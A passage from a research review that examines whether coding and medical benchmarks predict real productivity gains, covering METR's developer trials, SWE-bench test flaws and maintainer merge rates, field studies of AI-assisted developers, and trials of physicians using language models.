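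The time-horizon tasks also left out some of what the trial's developers had to deliver. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that all of the tasks could be scored automatically. METR thinks automatic scoring contributes to the gap between the benchmarks and the trial, because developers often give AI work that automatic tests can't fully assess.

### Different tasks and different users

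The two measurements also compared AI with different people. METR based the time horizon on experts who were new to the task, like a skilled engineer in the first week of a job. The trial's participants ranked, on average, about third among all contributors to their project. Suppose a task takes a newcomer 60 minutes and its maintainer 20, and either could finish it in 30 minutes with AI. The same AI would halve the newcomer's time but make the maintainer take 50% longer.

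Becker gives another reason why a model's success on separate tasks may not speed up a whole project. AI might do one part of a job faster than the developer would, but the developer may need to know how that part works to do the next one. Figuring that out may take more time than the AI saved, so it can make sense to do both parts without AI. A benchmark of independent tasks doesn't measure this extra time.

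If both measurements are right about different situations, AI should have helped more where the trial's developers most resembled newcomers. Two findings fit this prediction: the slowdown was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and developers didn't slow down on the third of tasks where they had expected AI to save the most time. Some individuals also did well, including Quentin Anthony, an early adopter of AI coding tools who trains AI models. He told DX, a software company, that he worked faster with AI during the trial. These comparisons are small, and none shows a dependable speedup on unfamiliar work. A better test would give the same tasks to maintainers and skilled newcomers, with and without AI.

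Automatic scoring and the setting in which developers used AI probably both contributed. None of the 15 attempts was ready to use, which differences between users can't explain. The same developers also slowed down more on familiar tasks, and if that difference is real, automatic scoring can't explain it. How much each factor contributed is unknown.

The participants were all expert maintainers, which limits how far the slowdown applies but doesn't make it wrong for them. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down most developers, and they consider large speedups on small new projects consistent with their results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the finding as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with newer tools and more developers, but it considers the data from that experiment unreliable, mainly because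 more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026).

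## Does code that passes automated tests satisfy human reviewers?

Automatic scoring may explain part of the gap between coding benchmarks and METR's trial. Researchers can check this by asking people whether they would use code that has passed the tests. Such a review costs less than a field trial because nobody has to work with the AI for weeks, and its standard is closer to real use than a benchmark's.

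### What tests leave unchecked

Open-source developers propose a change by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for revisions. SWE-bench Verified judges an AI's fix by running tests instead of asking a maintainer. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the problem. An AI's fix can therefore pass even if it breaks something that the project's other tests cover.

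Even a complete set of tests mostly checks what code does when it runs. Maintainers also want documentation, new tests for the new code, the project's usual formatting, and code that is easy to read and reuses existing functions. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt issues from its developer trial, including one that called for a function to cut up text without splitting an emoji. The model's function passed the human developer's tests and did the same job as the developer's own version. METR still thought it needed about 15 minutes of work, because it did not use an existing function, included redundant checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

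Five kinds of problem kept the 15 attempts that METR reviewed from being ready to merge:

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, the passing attempts had about as many problems as the failing ones, though four attempts is a very small sample. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

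### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four real maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the solutions, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were failing good code.

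METR didn't tell the maintainers which solutions came from an AI, although they could sometimes have guessed. The maintainers decided whether to merge each solution or request changes, much as they would at work. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

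The adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 30 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, a testing tool. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest solutions, so that figure may reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project.

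Maintainers rejected some passing solutions mainly for poor code quality, and others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing solutions for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models. The rejected code often needed more than minor corrections. Even when METR counted any solution that maintainers rated more than 80% finished as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

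It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

### From a test score to a merge rate

METR's figures allow a rough conversion. The five models passed the tests on about 57% of their attempts (265 of roughly 465). Maintainers would have merged about 22%, which is 34.9 points less, so they accepted about 39% of the passing solutions. For a model that scores 60% on the benchmark,

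expected merge rate = 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.23

Human-written solutions all pass the tests, and maintainers accepted 68% of them, so the model does about a third as well (0.23 / 0.68 = 0.34). With only 47 human solutions, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the ratio could be between 0.29 and 0.43 even if the other figures are exact.

The calculation leaves out revision. The models had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Suppose one round of comments rescued half of the passing solutions that maintainers had rejected (an invented figure). The merge rate would rise to

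0.60 × (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5) = 0.42

METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems. But each round of feedback takes a maintainer's time, which a merge rate doesn't measure.

Merge rates in ordinary use are higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that developers merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Copilot had the lowest rate of the agents, at 43%. These results are compatible with METR's, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for changes before merging. Good code can also go unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) links failures to merge to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes.

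Maintainers also merge code that turns out to have problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of merged code later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people working on the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant speed gain or made it slower. A maintainer's approval is therefore also a proxy for code quality, though it covers more of what matters than the tests do.

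### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can also fail a good solution. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem covered three bugs that a developer had fixed at once, but the description included only one of them.

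Even if all the problems that OpenAI didn't audit are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (about 16%) are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If passing the flawed problems requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

Some models had memorised some of the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three reproduced parts of the human solution or the exact wording of the problem, which suggests they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't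 revealed too much. The test didn't measure how many points memorisation added to the models' scores.

OpenAI's audit looked for faulty tests, while METR asked whether maintainers would merge code that had failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed solutions, and maintainers would have accepted the failed code on only one of 27 problems. Maintainers reject a lot of working code for other reasons, so METR's check probably understates how often the tests fail code that works. This may explain why its result seems to conflict with the audit. METR's sample was also small and not chosen at random.

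### Flaws that raise scores

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so its audit was likely to find tests that were too strict. Researchers who start with passing solutions instead find tests that are too lenient. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests on solutions from three AI systems, 7.8% of those that had passed the benchmark failed. After also counting incorrect solutions that the full tests missed, they estimated that reported scores were about 6 percentage points too high.

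In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write harder tests. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected about 20% of these, which lowered the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and the average score by 14.6 points. Some of the new tests may be too strict, which would exaggerate these drops. The flaws OpenAI found in its audit could have lowered scores by up to about 16 points, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark's errors raise or lower scores overall.

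In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation that July, after the audit reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Yet the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have passed more than about 70%, so models must be passing some broken tasks.

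The flaws affect scores in different ways:

| Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | Lowers them |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
| Tests barely check the requested feature | Raises them |
| Models saw the problem or solution in training | Raises them |
| Models find the solution in the project's history | Raises them |

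OpenAI's engineers found lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts to find suspicious tasks, so it may have missed others. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem, though it relied at least partly on Claude's analysis. In one task, a solution could pass only by treating "is not one of" as "is one of".

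VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, but the company makes a competing benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

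### When experts review AI research

Automated tests are even less suited to open-ended research, where part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

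The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

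Unlike the models in METR's merge study, these agents had many chances to revise. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. This suggests that feedback may fix flawed code more easily than flawed research, although a human expert's comments might have helped more than the AI reviewers' did.

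Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study had no human-written papers for comparison, which matters because conference reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Still, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from borderline, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

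## What have later field studies of developers found?

Field studies time developers at work or count what they produce, which comes closer to showing whether AI saves them time. A reviewer can't judge that from the finished code, but can judge whether the code is acceptable.

Early field studies found that AI tools made developers more productive. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2022, suggested code as a developer typed, and several companies ran randomized trials of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a productivity gain of roughly 26% from these trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers worked 21–56% faster in controlled experiments on isolated tasks. METR's 2025 trial used more capable tools but found a 19% slowdown among maintainers of large, old projects. METR then ran a second experiment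 to see whether newer tools had changed the result.

### METR's second experiment

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the experiment in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and some of the 47 new ones worked on smaller and younger projects. As before, developers chose their own tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one.

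| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the middle result a "speedup of -18%", meaning that these developers needed 18% less time with AI. The minus sign makes the figure easy to misread as a slowdown.

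Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows on its own that AI saved time. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost. If the estimates are independent, the original study's +19% and the newer study's −18% are a little over two standard errors apart, which is more than chance usually produces. But only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have been the ones AI had slowed least.

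### Why METR distrusts its own data

By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half of their submitted work without AI, so the experiment probably lost some of the people AI helps most.

Developers who joined could still decide which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the experiment.

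Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI (the numbers are invented). AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, which saves 30% overall. If the developer submits only the first six to an experiment, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if it is run perfectly.

METR found several other problems, and some of them have a less obvious direction:

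| Problem | Effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably lowers it, by making keen AI users more likely to refuse |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them | Probably lowers it, if they gave up on the longest tasks |
| Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran | Unclear: counting the wait as work lowers it, and forgetting short checks on the agent raises it |
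| Code quality, documentation and tests differed with and without AI | Unclear: it depends on which tasks got the extra work |

METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI caused more of the selection than the pay cut did. Overall, it thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

That argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect. If they couldn't predict which tasks AI would speed up, the tasks they held back would resemble the ones they submitted, and the bias would be small. METR's data allow a partial test, because developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the random assignment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12%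 on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

So the expectations seem to carry some information, though the evidence is weak. TFD reported no margins of error, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also tried a deliberately generous correction, which raised the estimated speedup to about 20% by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the best results in the sample. The correction is inconclusive because it extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand. If AI makes some people several times faster, most of that gain must come from work that was never in the experiment.

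METR has described the result with varying confidence. The February post says that AI likely speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration", though it also calls the method "now unreliable". The first description fits the intervals better. METR bases its belief that developers are now faster on the measured times, its conversations with developers, and the likely direction of the biases.

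### Pull requests at one company

Researchers can avoid these refusals by studying developers who already use AI, but then they lose random assignment. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

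Much else changed at the company over that period. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The main estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of monthly pull requests, and at the level of AI use in April 2026 it implies

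exp(0.38) = 1.46

or 46% more pull requests. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The build-up is harder to interpret, because people who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code.

The gain averaged about 22% over the whole period after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but the estimated gain depends on the method.

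The results are compatible with METR's. A developer who needs 18% less time per task can finish 1.22 times as many tasks (1/0.82) in the same hours. That matches the 22% average, but it is weak evidence of agreement because METR's interval for returning developers runs from 0.92 to 1.61 times as many tasks.

He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if people were splitting up their work. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not reverse changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, although many defects never lead to a reversal.

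The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a non-significant 12% in older ones. That difference fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on mature projects. It fits METR's second experiment less well, because the new recruits had younger projects but a smaller estimated time saving than the other participants. The estimates for the two groups are too imprecise for this to be strong evidence against the pattern.

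It is also unclear how much of the company's gain came from better models. He and colleagues estimated the effect of three model releases, then tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The made-up release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

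### From written code to used software

A pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several later steps. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately. This was not a randomized study either. After developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, their output had multiplied as follows:

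| Outcome | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from AI is 180% when measured by commits and 30% when measured by releases. Each count is a proxy for the ones below it, and in these data each overstates the gain in the next.

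Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that each stage still needs, such as review and design decisions. In their model, if output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. They estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

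Demirer and colleagues find 36–40% more commits with autocomplete alone, compared with a gain of roughly 26% in the randomized Copilot trials. The studies may not measure exactly the same outcome, but the comparison suggests that the observational estimates are somewhat high. One possible reason is that people adopt a tool when they are about to start a big project. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, which can't rule this out.

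Releases are an imperfect measure too. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year even if AI doubles how much each one contains, so the 30% could understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for applications, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves.

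Chen and Stratton (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. The time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers did much of the additional reviewing, which may be one reason its output kept rising.

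The average effect across all programmers may be much smaller than the effect on keen adopters. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised online code contributions by 3.6%.

### Which tasks should a study time?

Time saved per task depends on the list of tasks, though it seems more concrete than a count of pull requests. METR (2026) gives the example of a developer who writes documents and pull requests. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. If the developer spends five hours on documents and five on pull requests, the output is five documents and one pull request before AI, and five of each with AI.

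With AI, the old list of work would take 6 hours instead of 10, a gain of 67%. The new list would have taken 30 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. The gain in value lies between these two figures only if people spend their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the gain is 124%.

Studies of what people do with AI usually measure the tasks people choose when they have AI, so they tend to report the largest gains. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR considers a soft upper bound on the staff's real gains. In a small sample from one staff member, nearly half of the pull requests were work they would not have done without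 AI. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, and METR's trials could not fully capture this way of working because they covered one task at a time. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in value.

Activity counts can also be converted into value, given enough assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. His simplest model then gives

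8^0.5 = 2.83

times as much research output per person. Kwa's answer changes little when he varies how well code can replace other work. It looks hard to reconcile with the severe bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues find, but their calculation holds human effort at later stages fixed, while his lets researchers move the time they save on coding to whatever is holding them up.

Kwa's result is more sensitive to what the additional code is worth. A rough estimate from METR's first trial is that AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same function. If that is right, a version of Kwa's model that separates routine from high-stakes code gives an estimate of 1.84 to 2.08, compared with his central estimate of about 2.5. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

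### Has the gap between benchmarks and trials closed?

In early 2025, benchmarks and trials pointed in opposite directions on AI's effect, but they probably no longer do. METR's returning developers were slower with AI in the first experiment and apparently faster in the second, and most of the second experiment's known biases understate the gains. The three large observational studies all find more coding activity after people adopt AI, and their weaknesses differ from METR's.

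The size of the gain is still unknown, because METR's study lost the people and tasks that matter most for estimating it. For new recruits, METR's interval excludes a time saving of more than 15% on the tasks they submitted. Late-2025 agents therefore probably did not halve the time for ordinary work on these projects that developers would still do by hand, though they may have done so for other tasks.

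METR has considered paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make developers more likely to refuse and lower the statistical power. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoided refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure how much either one helps. It also used only one task, which a computer can score.

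METR has also studied a company's whole research effort. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Model improvement is closer to Anthropic's goal than merged code is. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on an index of benchmark results, which METR warned covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

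## Do doctors diagnose better with a model that outscores them?

Medicine allows a more direct comparison than software, because a model, doctors, and doctors who use the model can all answer the same written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, with GPT-4 and 50 US physicians. About half were residents, who are still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

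Doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, and its adjusted lead over doctors working without it was 16 points. Using that lead to predict how much doctors would gain from GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated the gain, since 16 points is twice the top of the trial's interval. The interval does not rule out a gain of several points, however.

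### What the scores measured

The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 can't have memorised them. For each one, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused this scheme and gives its maximum as 19 points. Only two of those points are for the final diagnosis, and most of the rest are for the findings.

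A missing answer scores zero, which favors thoroughness. GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds, while a doctor who spends nine minutes on a case may notice a finding and not write it down. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from fuller answers rather than better diagnosis. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of doctors without it of being at least partly right, though the interval (0.9 to 4.0) is consistent with no difference.

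The 92% score also came from outside the randomized comparison, which covered only the two groups of doctors. To get it, the researchers refined a prompt over several drafts, then gave GPT-4 each of the six complete cases three times. The doctors had no training in prompting and could use GPT-4 however they liked. The 16-point gap between 92% and 76% therefore reflects both the doctors' involvement and the better prompt. The gap is also imprecise, with an interval of 2 to 30 points. Since doctors had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts, the 92% isn't an estimate of how well GPT-4 would do with a patient in the room.

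### Trials that found a gain

The same group then tested decisions about treatment and care in a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes 92 physicians who worked on five cases with or without GPT-4. A panel of experts had agreed the marking schemes in advance. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but doctors who had it took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

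Everett and colleagues went back to the diagnostic cases and changed how doctors used the model. They gave 70 physicians a customised GPT-4 and showed them how to paste in the whole case. An "AI-first" group could consult it from the start. An "AI-second" group answered alone, then pasted in the case and their answers. They received a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed, then decided whether to revise. The AI-second group's unaided answers averaged 75%, which served as the baseline. Their final answers averaged 82%, and the AI-first group's averaged 85%.

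This trial had no separate control group. The AI-second result compares the same doctors before and after a second look at the case, and some of them might have improved just by thinking again. The AI-first result is more convincing because it compares randomly formed groups. But the doctors who supplied its baseline knew they would get another attempt, and may have put less effort into the first.

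*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar before-and-after design with 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that searches and cites medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions.

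One can compare these studies by asking how much of the model's lead the doctors captured:

share of lead captured = (doctors with model − doctors alone) / (model alone − doctors alone)

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
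| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

These shares are rough. The interval in the first trial is consistent with a share anywhere from below zero to about 44%. Everett and colleagues report 87% for the model alone in their results but 90% in their abstract, and using the higher figure would reduce their shares to 47% and 67%.

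The largest of the recent trials used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. In *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint they have since updated, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, based on written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone.

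Their score combines precision (the share of a plan's actions that experts considered appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included), and gives more weight to actions where a mistake could do more harm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%, so leaving things out lowers the score substantially. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the writer had only implied it, and that doctors may not see some of the counselling and follow-up as their job. As in the first trial, a model that writes everything down has an advantage that may not matter to a patient.

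### Which change made the difference?

The table makes it look more certain than it is that doctors failed with a plain chatbot in 2023 and succeeded once someone designed a better way to use it. If GPT-4 had the same true effect in the diagnostic and management trials, results as far apart as 2 and 6.5 points would still occur about one time in five. The difference between the 2-point result and the AI-first gain of 9.9 points is harder to attribute to chance, but a difference that large would still occur about one time in twenty if the true effects were the same.

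The redesign is still a plausible cause. Pasting in the whole case gives the model the same information as the researchers' own prompt did, and shows the doctor a full analysis. A third of the AI-second group did nothing with the model beyond this required step, and every doctor in that third changed at least one answer.

The doctors in the trial a year later also used chatbots more often. Only 16% of doctors in the first trial used one at least weekly, compared with 33% of the later trial's AI-first group and 42% of its AI-second group. Within the first trial, doctors who used chatbots more than monthly gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but both intervals are so wide that the comparison is nearly worthless. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial improved with an ordinary chat window and a much stronger model, so a special workflow may not be necessary. That trial also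 collected 606 answers, compared with 244 in the first, which made a small gain easier to detect. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to a plain chatbot or a guided workflow built on the same model.

Everett and colleagues did randomize one feature, the order, and found no significant difference in total scores (3 points in favour of AI first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6). However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that a second opinion is less useful when the first has influenced it. The transcripts suggest that the doctor's answers influenced the model, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering them.

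### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

Goh and colleagues' trial did not test why doctors gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion* lists proposed reasons, including poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions, but notes that all were untested.

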